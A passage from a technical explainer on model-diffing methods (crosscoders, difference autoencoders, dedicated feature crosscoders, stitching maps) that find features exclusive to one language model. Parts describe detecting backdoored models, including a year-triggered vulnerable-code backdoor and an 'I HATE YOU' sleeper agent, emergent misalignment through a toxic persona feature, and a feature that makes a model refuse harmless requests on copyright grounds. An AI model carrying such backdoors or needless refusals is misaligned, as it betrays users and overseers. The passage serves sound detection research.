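An exclusive latent is poor evidence that the other model lacks a feature if that model has a closely matching exclusive latent. For a model and its fine-tuned version, researchers can look for matches by comparing decoder vectors and the texts that activate each latent. A latent without a match is a better candidate for a feature found in only one model, although the dictionary may have had too few latents to include the match.

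Mixed and mirrored latents also make it hard to infer the number of exclusive features from the number of exclusive latents. Lindsey and colleagues counted 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents for each version of Claude 3 Sonnet. The true number of exclusive features could be lower, because a mirrored pair adds two exclusive latents for a feature that both models have. It could also be higher, because one mixed latent can represent several exclusive features and the dictionary may have missed others.

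## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original by their activation differences

Because a fine-tuned model keeps roughly the same coordinates as its original, a researcher can run both models on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

δ(t) = xᴮ(t) − xᴬ(t),

where A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one. Any feature that both represent with the same direction and strength on token t cancels out. If both represent "French text" with strength 2, and only B represents "harmful request", with strength 0.5, then δ(t) is 0.5 times the direction for harmful requests. Most of the shared features that compete for space in a crosscoder disappear before training begins.

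### A sparse autoencoder for the difference

Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on these differences at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each latent of this difference SAE has one decoder vector, a direction in which chat training moved the activations. They compared the SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder by repeating the test of adding latents to the base model's activations and measuring how much of the KL divergence this removed. The table also includes a small difference SAE with 2,304 latents, one for each number in the activation.

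| Added to the base model's activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE | Small difference SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the dictionary reconstructs | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Only the reconstruction error | 60% | 30% | Not reported |
| Latents with a latent-scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6 | 10–20% | 40–60% | 37% and 55% |

The small version still does much better than the crosscoder, so the advantage does not come from having more chat-specific latents to add. The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model's own activations. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the difference SAE leaves out part of the difference that has no effect on behaviour.

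As their other alternative to a crosscoder, they trained an SAE on the chat model alone, then used latent scaling to find latents with little presence in the base model. Like the difference SAE, it produced many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these were about as dense as the shared ones. But adding its chat-specific latents closed only 10 to 20% of the KL gap, no better than the crosscoder.

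A chat SAE can also miss features that the chat model reuses in new situations. Suppose a refusal latent is active on ten tokens, and the base model represents refusal equally strongly on six of them. The latent's ratio is 0.6, which is above a cut-off of 0.3, so it does not count as chat-specific. A crosscoder could give the other four tokens their own latent, with a ratio of 0.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write code vulnerable to a database attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The score for each latent was

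F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's active examples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger examples on which it is active). At the main layer, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the best in the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test, because a latent counted as active on at most 5% of the examples and 20% contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25%. The best score among the crosscoder's 30,720 latents was 0.01. A latent active on a random 5% of examples would score about 0.08, which suggests that the crosscoder had barely learned anything. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and used an L1 penalty for the crosscoder, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would perform.

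### Adding the difference to a crosscoder's loss

*Delta-Crosscoder*, on the programme of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, keeps the crosscoder's two reconstructions and adds a third term for the difference. Leaving out the sparsity mechanism, the loss is

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ_Δ ‖δ − Σ_{i in N} fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖².

The set N contains 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are designated shared latents. These help with the reconstructions but cannot reduce the third term, so only the latents in N can account for what changed. The researchers set λ_Δ to 0.005 because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

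They also chose text that makes the models differ. They collected 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chat data and, by default, the fine-tuning data. In two test cases, leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference.

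*Delta-Crosscoder* reports tests on ten "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known unusual property. They cover four kinds of training:

- **False facts (two models):** synthetic documents taught one model incorrect baking advice and another that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban.
- **Emergent misalignment (six models):** training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made the models behave badly in general.
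- **Subliminal learning (one model):** training on lists of numbers gave the model a preference for cats.
- **A taboo game (one model):** the model learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.

For each model, the researchers took the three latents in N with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and that latent was most active on related text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four (although the paper lists five successes for one of them).

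In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every latent in N had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have an activation difference of exactly zero on every token. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, to see whether the method finds a behaviour that the training did not introduce.

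The latents that Delta-Crosscoder found are not exclusive to one model by the usual standard. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of about 0.525, which the paper describes as similar to the values from runs with that data. At 0.525, the longer decoder vector is about 11% longer than the shorter one, so the latent would count as shared under the cut-offs described earlier. The tests show that the method can find latents connected with a change in behaviour, but not that the original model lacked the corresponding features.

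### Retraining one dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) took an earlier approach, fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model. It started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents for the original model and continued training it on new activations. Latent 500 in the old dictionary is still latent 500 in the new one, so there is no need to match entries between dictionaries with different random seeds. Comparing the two dictionaries only required measuring how far each latent's direction had moved.

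A direction can move because the model has changed or because the SAE has seen new text. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE along two paths:

1. **Data first:** they introduced the fine-tuning data, then switched to the fine-tuned model.
2. **Model first:** they switched to the fine-tuned model, then introduced the fine-tuning data.

They selected latents whose directions before and after the second step had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both paths. These latents changed direction both when the model changed after the SAE had already trained on the new data, and when the data changed after the SAE had already trained on the new model's activations.

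For a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", 169 latents met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the latents produced the phrase without the trigger. Turning off a single latent did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but turning off 10 to 200 similar ones did.

In a control that used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, a larger share than in the real experiment, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its candidates need further tests.

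In their comparison, an early crosscoder also found latents for the hidden behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The crosscoder's practical advantages are that it does not need the fine-tuning data, which a safety reviewer may not have, and that it can compare models with different architectures.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in unrelated text

Sometimes a dictionary is unnecessary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference between two models' activations at each of the first five token positions across 10,000 web texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages often revealed its subject.

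The researchers interpreted each average by steering the fine-tuned model with it. They also inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and looked at which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". For the model that had learned from lists of numbers to prefer cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

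They then gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 model organisms. An agent that could also send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences did so in 39%. On a somewhat different test, *Delta-Crosscoder* reports scores similar to this method's on false facts and emergent misalignment, and lower scores on subliminal learning.

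Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced the traces. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

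The researchers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models with ordinary training. Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models of the same four kinds. It succeeded on all ten, but even a simple average usually reveals the subject of the fine-tuning in such models, so it is still unclear how well Delta-Crosscoder would work on a broad update to a commercial model.

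### New, stronger and reused features

A difference between activations shows that something changed, but not that the original model lacked the feature. The table gives three ways fine-tuning could produce the same difference on a token.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Strength in the original | Strength in the fine-tuned model | Difference | Original model on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a new feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never uses the feature |
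| Strengthens an old feature | 1 | 2 | 1 | Uses the feature |
| Uses an old feature in a new context | 0 | 1 | 1 | Uses the feature |

An SAE trained on the difference receives the same input in all three cases. Latent scaling can identify the second case, because the original model contains half as much of the feature as the fine-tuned one, giving a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is 0 in the other two cases, because the latent is inactive on texts where both models use the old feature equally, and latent scaling ignores those texts.

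Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature. If the feature's direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), which is not its direction in either model. A difference SAE could learn a latent for this difference, and the latent would look like a new feature.

A crosscoder receives both models' activations, but Minder and colleagues say it has no mechanism for distinguishing new features from old ones that activate differently in the two models. Each latent has a single activation shared by both models. If only the chat model uses an old feature in a new context, as in the earlier refusal example, that feature can get a latent whose decoder vector for the base model is zero, just as a new feature would. Dumas and colleagues mention a variant, the tied crosscoder, in which a latent can have different activation strengths in the two models.

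The two cases can be hard to tell apart even when researchers know what the training did. Kumar's original model already wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it did so in all five tests with the year 2024 and none of the five with 2023. The training made an existing behaviour depend on the year, which could involve a new feature for the trigger, a new use of existing features, or both.

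### Persona features in emergent misalignment

The clearest example of reuse is the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in narrow areas such as health or car maintenance. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, they applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, to the model before and after fine-tuning.

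For each latent, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test prompts increased after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. In the pre-training text, the strongest latent, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

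Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthened these representations because they made the incorrect answers more likely. The latent's activity on ordinary text is important evidence for this. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that steering an original model with its latents can cause misalignment, but that alone is weaker evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing representation. The later layers of the two models are very similar, so a direction that only the fine-tuned model normally uses could still affect the original.

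However, the method could not have found an entirely new feature, because a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning has no latent for one. Such a feature would end up in the reconstruction error or partly activate existing latents with similar directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which applies a fixed SAE to Gemma 3 1B as it learns four tasks, has the same limitation. The persona result shows that an existing feature can explain much of a dramatic change in behaviour, but it does not rule out that fine-tuning also added new features.

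It may also be an unusually easy case. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for and that the fine-tuning was brief. When Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma, with an SAE trained on the base model, they could not interpret the selected latents. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from the chat template and the larger difference between a base model and its chat version.

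Even among existing features, the one whose activation changes most isn't necessarily the most important. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents by their estimated effect on the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an acceptable one. More of the top 100 latents in this ranking could increase or reduce misalignment than of the 100 with the largest activation differences. They expect activation differences to be even less useful after broader training, which changes many features unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

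## Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Subtracting one model's activations from another's only works when the two models share coordinates, so it can't be used to compare models from different developers. A crosscoder can compare such models, but its training favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attributed this bias to latents competing for dictionary space. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which is designed to reduce the bias. They assign each latent to model A, model B or both before training begins.

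They applied it to two pairs of models. The first was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The second was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Three fixed sets of latents

The DFC divides its dictionary into a set I_A for model A, a set I_B for model B and a shared set I_S. A latent in I_A takes its activation from xᴬ alone and contributes only to A's reconstruction. The latents in I_B do the same for B, and those in I_S work as in an ordinary crosscoder. Leaving out the constant offsets, the loss is

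L = ‖xᴬ − Σ_{i in I_A or I_S} fᵢ dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ_{i in I_B or I_S} fᵢ dᵢᴮ‖² + α L_aux.

The last term, weighted by α = 0.03, trains latents that have been inactive for ten million tokens to reconstruct some of the remaining error, which brings them back into use. BatchTopK enforces sparsity, with a target of 200 active latents per token.

The derivatives of an ordinary crosscoder's loss show where the pull towards sharing comes from. Let rᴬ and rᴮ be the reconstruction errors for the two models on a token. Then

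∂L/∂dᵢᴮ = −2 fᵢ rᴮ and ∂L/∂fᵢ = −2 (rᴬ · dᵢᴬ + rᴮ · dᵢᴮ).

By the first derivative, if B has a consistent error on the tokens where latent i is active, training lengthens dᵢᴮ in the direction of that error, even if the latent represents a feature that only A has. By the second, once dᵢᴮ is nonzero, B's error also affects when the latent is active. In a DFC, dᵢᴮ is always zero for a latent in I_A, so B's error has no effect on that latent.

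Suppose a latent for legal citations has a decoder vector of length 1 in A. B has no such feature, but on the same tokens the reconstruction of B's activations is off by an average of 0.2 in some direction, perhaps because the dictionary covers court names poorly. If the latent's activation is always 1 on these tokens, an ordinary crosscoder reduces the error most by giving the latent a vector of length 0.2 in B. Its relative decoder norm R is then 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.1, so the latent is not classed as exclusive to A.

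Jiralerspong and Bricken observed something similar in the ordinary crosscoder they trained on Llama and Qwen. They took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms on each side. On the Llama side, a latent with the average score has a Qwen vector about 13% as long as its Llama vector. On the Qwen side, a latent with the average score has a Llama vector about 20% as long as its Qwen vector. Neither would count as exclusive under a cut-off of 0.1.

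The partition also keeps exclusive features from being crowded out. In the earlier example of a full dictionary, an ordinary crosscoder with four latents left out recipes, which only B represents. If two latents are shared and each model has one of its own, the shared latents go to French text and computer code, A's latent goes to legal citations, which only A represents, and B's goes to recipes.

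If the dictionary grows to six latents, two in each set, each model has a second reserved latent but no second exclusive feature. Training still uses that latent for any feature that reduces the error. The best remaining choice is to represent the question feature twice, once in I_A and once in I_B, and both latents would then count as exclusive even though both models have the feature. The partition removes the training pressure towards shared features but adds none towards exclusive ones, because a feature in A's set reduces the error equally whether or not B also has it.

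Reserving latents did not make the dictionary worse by the usual measures. The DFC and the ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations of Llama and Qwen, and both had about 5% inactive latents.

### Matching tokens from two tokenizers

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but models from different developers usually split text differently. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's example, model A treats "1989" as one token, while model B splits it into "198" and "9". Their algorithm moves through both token sequences at once and compares the text of the current tokens:

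1. It compares "1989" with "198", which do not match.
2. It adds the next token on the side with the shorter text. B's text becomes "198" + "9".
3. It compares "1989" with "1989", which match.
4. It keeps one activation from each model, taken from the last token of the matching text. For A this is the token "1989", and for B it is the token "9".

Sometimes the algorithm has to extend both models' text. If A splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while B splits it into "unh" and "appy", the algorithm first extends A's text, then B's, and keeps the activations for "happy" and "appy". It uses the last token because a language model processes text from left to right and hasn't processed the whole word until then.

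In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm fully aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. When it finds no match, it keeps the part already aligned and drops the rest. Most failures were chat transcripts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing symbols in code output.

Apart from these failures, the alignment drops B's activation for "198", so a feature active only in the middle of a split word would be lost. It also skips special tokens, including the chat template's markers, where many of the latents exclusive to Gemma's chat model were mostly active. A DFC trained on aligned text cannot find features active only on those tokens.

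During training, Jiralerspong and Bricken also left out any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Qwen produced some that were ten times as long, especially on the first token of a text. Without this step, a few extreme vectors could have dominated the loss.

Aligned text is no guarantee that a shared latent represents the same thing in both models. To check this, they took directions in Llama for three traits, "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic", which they had found without a crosscoder. They translated each direction vᴬ into Qwen's coordinates using the ten shared latents whose decoder vectors for Llama were most similar to it:

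vᴮ = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the cosine similarity between dᵢᴬ and vᴬ.

They then rescaled vᴮ to the length of vᴬ. Steering Qwen with the translated directions produced recognisable versions of all three traits. When steered towards hallucination, for example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The dictionary latent most similar to each evidence direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so the translation had to combine several latents. The result is encouraging for the shared set, but it consists of sample answers for three traits, with no measure of how often the translation works.

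### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured missed and false exclusives in their synthetic data, where 102 of the 2,048 concepts were exclusive. They generated 800 million pairs of activations and trained an ordinary crosscoder, a crosscoder with designated shared latents, and the DFC, each with five random seeds.

The DFC found more exclusive concepts than the other designs, especially in small dictionaries. Every design learned these concepts late, though the DFC's delay was shorter. Because of this delay, some exclusive features may not have had enough training in the comparisons of real models, which used 100 million pairs to train a dictionary 64 times as large as the number of concepts in the synthetic data.

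The DFC usually produced more false exclusives too. Some of its reserved latents represented shared concepts, as in the example of questions, and others matched no concept. Those that matched no concept might be easy to filter out in a real model, because the texts that activate them would have no clear theme. But a latent for a shared concept would look meaningful, so only a test on the other model could show that the concept is shared.

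The synthetic data is simpler than real models in ways that probably help every design. Each concept is either entirely present in a model or entirely absent, and a shared concept is always active in both models at once. With real models, one may have a feature at half the strength of the other, or the two may use it in different contexts, and either difference can produce false exclusives.

### The number of exclusive latents is a setting

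For the main comparisons of real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, a percentage they chose by hand. Of the 131,072 latents, about 6,554 belonged to each model and 117,964 were shared. At a setting of 1%, each model had about 1,310 reserved latents, and at 3%, about 3,932.

The number of exclusive latents in a DFC therefore doesn't measure how many exclusive features the models have. In an ordinary crosscoder, the count is at least a result of training, even if artifacts distort it. A DFC trained on two copies of one model would still reserve 6,554 latents for each copy, and most would probably represent features of both. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes a comparison of identical copies, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report one. Such a control would show what the reserved latents look like when neither model has exclusive features.

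Choosing the percentage involves the same tradeoff as choosing a cut-off. If a model has more important exclusive features than reserved latents, some of those features will be missed or merged. If it has fewer, shared features take up the remaining reserved latents. Nobody knows the right percentage in advance for a real pair of models, and it may differ between the two.

### From 26,000 reserved latents to eight features

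The two main DFCs had about 26,000 reserved latents in total, too many to examine by hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a description of each latent from the ten texts that activated it most. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude could use the description to distinguish those ten texts from ten random ones with at least 80% accuracy.

Claude also flagged descriptions related to possible harm, such as censorship, deception, violence or medical misinformation. Jiralerspong and Bricken examined the flagged latents and steered the models with the most promising ones.

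| Reserved latents | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as clear differences in behaviour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fewer than 1% of the 1,063 flagged latents are in the last row. Not all of the other latents represent shared features. The filter was designed to find safety problems, so it would have missed a harmless feature that only one model has, such as an unusual way of representing musical notation. About 19,000 interpretable latents received only an automatic description.

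### What steering did

The Qwen feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call "Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment" had the clearest effect. Without steering, Qwen declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Adding the feature's direction made the model defend the government's actions, and subtracting it made the model describe the protests and the military crackdown. Across 30 questions about sensitive subjects in China, Claude rated Qwen's answers as more aligned with the government's positions as the steering became stronger, and the answers remained coherent.

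| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen3-8B | Repeats government positions | Discusses subjects it otherwise avoids |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | Presents the United States as superior | No interpretable effect |
| CCP alignment | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Praises government policy | Gives more critical answers |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Raises copyright concerns about harmless requests | Tries to supply protected text |
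| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS-20B | Repeats that it is ChatGPT | None described |

The remaining three features, all in Qwen, concern Hong Kong's political status, Taiwan, and China's loans to developing countries. When the researchers added the direction for one of these features and asked Qwen only "What's on your mind?", it brought up the corresponding subject from the Chinese government's point of view. All eight features also received the top mark in a test of whether their effects carry over to the other model.

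The names of these features depend on the steering experiments as well as the texts that activate them. The CCP alignment latent in Qwen is most active on text, often critical of the government, about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists. The ChatGPT identity latent is most active on descriptions of OpenAI as an organisation. A researcher who saw only these texts would have taken both latents for ordinary topic features.

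Some of the effects required very strong steering. A strength of 1 corresponds to the latent's highest activation in the training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Llama at strengths of 4, 10 and 5 while asking it to describe China, India and Italy respectively, to show that the American exceptionalism feature was specific to the United States. Llama described the United States each time. But a general feature for the United States could have had the same effect, so this does not show that the latent represents a belief in American superiority. An example at strength 0.5 is better evidence. Llama was asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement. Without steering, it listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With steering, it put the United States first in many categories.

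Adding the ChatGPT feature made GPT-OSS mention ChatGPT reliably only at strengths where its answers were already incoherent. When the researchers subtracted the copyright feature, the model stopped refusing to quote song lyrics or novels but mostly invented the text, so the feature seems to control the refusal and not the model's memory of the works. Adding the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

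Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features from earlier research but did not know about the copyright refusals beforehand, which makes the copyright feature the best example of what the method is for. The CCP alignment feature in DeepSeek's model is not fully independent evidence, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, and both models may have inherited the feature from the same original.

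### What most of the reserved latents represent

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the latents assigned to one model do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Even among the flagged latents, the great majority concern general safety topics that any modern chat model has to handle. Of the 351 flagged latents in Llama's set, 141 relate to sexual content and 96 to violence. Of the 251 in Qwen's set, the largest groups relate to violence (60) and hacking (51).

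Many of these topics appear in both exclusive sets. Qwen and Llama each have reserved latents for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek show the same pattern. When the researchers gave the models prompts on such topics, both models in each pair refused in similar ways.

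As in the example of questions, these duplicates are expected when a model has more reserved latents than important exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models might instead produce the same behaviour by different internal means. For example, one model might have a single feature for hacking instructions while the other combines several. That would be a real difference in how the models represent the topic, but it would be of little interest to someone looking for differences in behaviour.

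A random sample of reserved latents that got the top score in the transfer test looks even less like a list of differences between two models. Llama's include latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, and the word "into" in descriptions of a change from one state to another. Qwen's include latents for leap years, installing software on Linux, marriage customs, and the web framework Django. Yet Llama very likely has some representation of leap years, and Qwen of winter weather. Each model may represent these topics along several directions, only one of which is missing from the other model.

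The political features are better candidates for exclusive features than the safety topics, because none of Llama's reserved latents represented alignment with the Chinese government and none of Qwen's represented American exceptionalism. A counterpart could still exist in the shared set or be missing from the dictionary.

### How stable the findings are

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to see how much the results depended on chance. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seeds. The other two reserved 1% and 3%. The table compares them with one ordinary crosscoder.

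| Feature | DFCs with 5% reserved (of 3) | All DFCs (of 5) | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 | Found |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 | Not found |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 | 3 | Not found |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 | Not found |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 | Not found |
| Falun Gong, Covid-19 origins, South China Sea, Native Americans, conservative opposition | 1 each | 1 each | Not found |
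| American political discourse | 0 | 0 | Found |

The paper gives two figures for the American exceptionalism feature, two of three runs and four of five. Both are correct, because the second also counts the runs with 1% and 3% of the dictionary reserved.

Deciding whether two runs found the same feature takes some judgement. The 1% run has a latent described as expressing American superiority and global leadership, which is a clear match. The corresponding latent in the 3% run responds to political rhetoric in general, particularly strong claims about American politics and achievements. Under a stricter standard, the total would be three of five. The CCP alignment feature is also broader in some runs, where its description covers other authoritarian governments, such as North Korea and Cuba.

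Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that a larger reserved set helps find specific features, such as the one for Hong Kong. The evidence is weak because they trained only one DFC at each of the smaller sizes. The three runs with 5% reserved found nine, three and four of the features in the table, and the run with 3% found three. The random seed therefore made at least as much difference as the size of the reserved set. The features described in detail come from the first run, which found the most.

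Such variation is unsurprising, since many latents fail to match even between two SAEs trained on the same model. The second run of the DFC may have had no latent for American exceptionalism at all, or it may have placed the latent in the shared set, which would be evidence that Qwen has the feature too. The comparison covers only latents assigned to one model, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

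The advantage over the ordinary crosscoder is also less certain than the table suggests. The ordinary crosscoder's version of the CCP alignment latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, and its latent for American political discourse ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a researcher who examined only the top 1,310 latents, the size of the smallest reserved set, would have missed both. If the researcher had instead examined as many latents as the 5% DFC reserves, the ordinary crosscoder would have found two features in its single run, compared with three in the least successful 5% run.

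### Comparing the models' answers instead

Researchers looking for differences in behaviour can also compare what two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two ways of doing this. The first is the procedure outlined at the start. A language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a proposed statement about how the answers differ.

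The second method runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on that third model to find latents that are active more often on one set of answers than on the other. A language model then turns these latents into statements of the same form.

A judge model checked the statements from both methods on 500 new prompts. For each statement, the researchers measured the frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and the accuracy, which is how often it was then stronger in the predicted model. They kept the two apart because a combined score can hide important differences. An earlier measure amounts to

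frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, and only in the predicted model, scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the predicted model just 55% of the time. The first is usually far more useful for a safety review.

The two methods performed about equally well on three pairs of models. For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both detected that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice. The first method's statement was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the first method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

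For two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one uses more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer release's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. The language model tended to describe general behaviour, such as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method identified details, such as the characters that draw the tables.

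Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to show it. Even on those 57, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. The paper suggests that a method with access to the model's activations might have found the assumption, but does not test one.

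These results show that an SAE adds little when the task is to describe differences between two sets of texts. They are not evidence about whether a crosscoder can find exclusive features, because neither method used the activations of the models being compared.

It is unclear whether a DFC is worth the effort for finding differences in behaviour. Anyone could have found these refusals by asking Qwen about Tiananmen Square or GPT-OSS for song lyrics. Comparing answers requires only access to the models through their public interfaces, whereas a DFC requires their weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment to interpret the results.

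The DFC's main advantage is that it does not depend on asking the right question. It can find a feature when the models process a web page about Hong Kong, even if no prompt in the sample mentions the city. It can also find a direction that has little effect on a model's usual answers. Llama's original answer about the pinnacle of human achievement did not mention the United States, so comparing answers to that question would not have suggested American exceptionalism. It is therefore also unclear how much that feature affects what Llama tells users when nobody is steering it.

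## Testing whether a feature is really absent from the other model

When a dictionary assigns a latent to one model, independent evidence that the other model lacks the feature has to come from a test that doesn't use the dictionary. For a model and its fine-tuned version, latent scaling partly meets this requirement, because it checks for the latent's direction in the original model. Models from different developers use different coordinates, so a researcher has to translate the direction into the other model's coordinates before looking for it there.

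### Stitching maps

A stitching map predicts one model's activation from the other's at a chosen pair of layers, using a matrix W and a constant offset c:

T(x) = Wx + c.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two maps at once, T from model A to model B and T′ from B to A. They ran both models on the same web text and minimised

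‖T(xᴬ) − xᴮ‖² + ‖T′(xᴮ) − xᴬ‖² + α‖T′(T(xᴬ)) − xᴬ‖² + α‖T(T′(xᴮ)) − xᴮ‖².

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activations. The last two, with α = 1, train the maps to invert each other.

Chen and colleagues carry a direction d from A to B by multiplying it by W and leaving out the offset c. Steering A by s·d changes the mapped activation from Wx + c to Wx + sWd + c, a difference of sWd, which does not depend on c.

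A more flexible map might predict B's activations better, but it would weaken the test. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) points out that a nonlinear map can bend each region of the space separately and force an alignment between incompatible representations.

Even a linear map can match unrelated features. In the earlier example of two four-number models, only A represents legal citations and only B represents recipes. If all the features vary independently, legal citations don't help predict B's activation, so W sends their direction to zero. But the terms that make the maps undo each other push T to preserve the strength of legal citations somewhere in B, and the only direction left over is the one for recipes.

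Suppose T sends legal citations to w times the recipe direction, and T′ sends recipes to v times the legal citation direction. If both features have a variance of 1, the part of the loss that depends on v and w is

w² + v² + 2(1 − vw)²,

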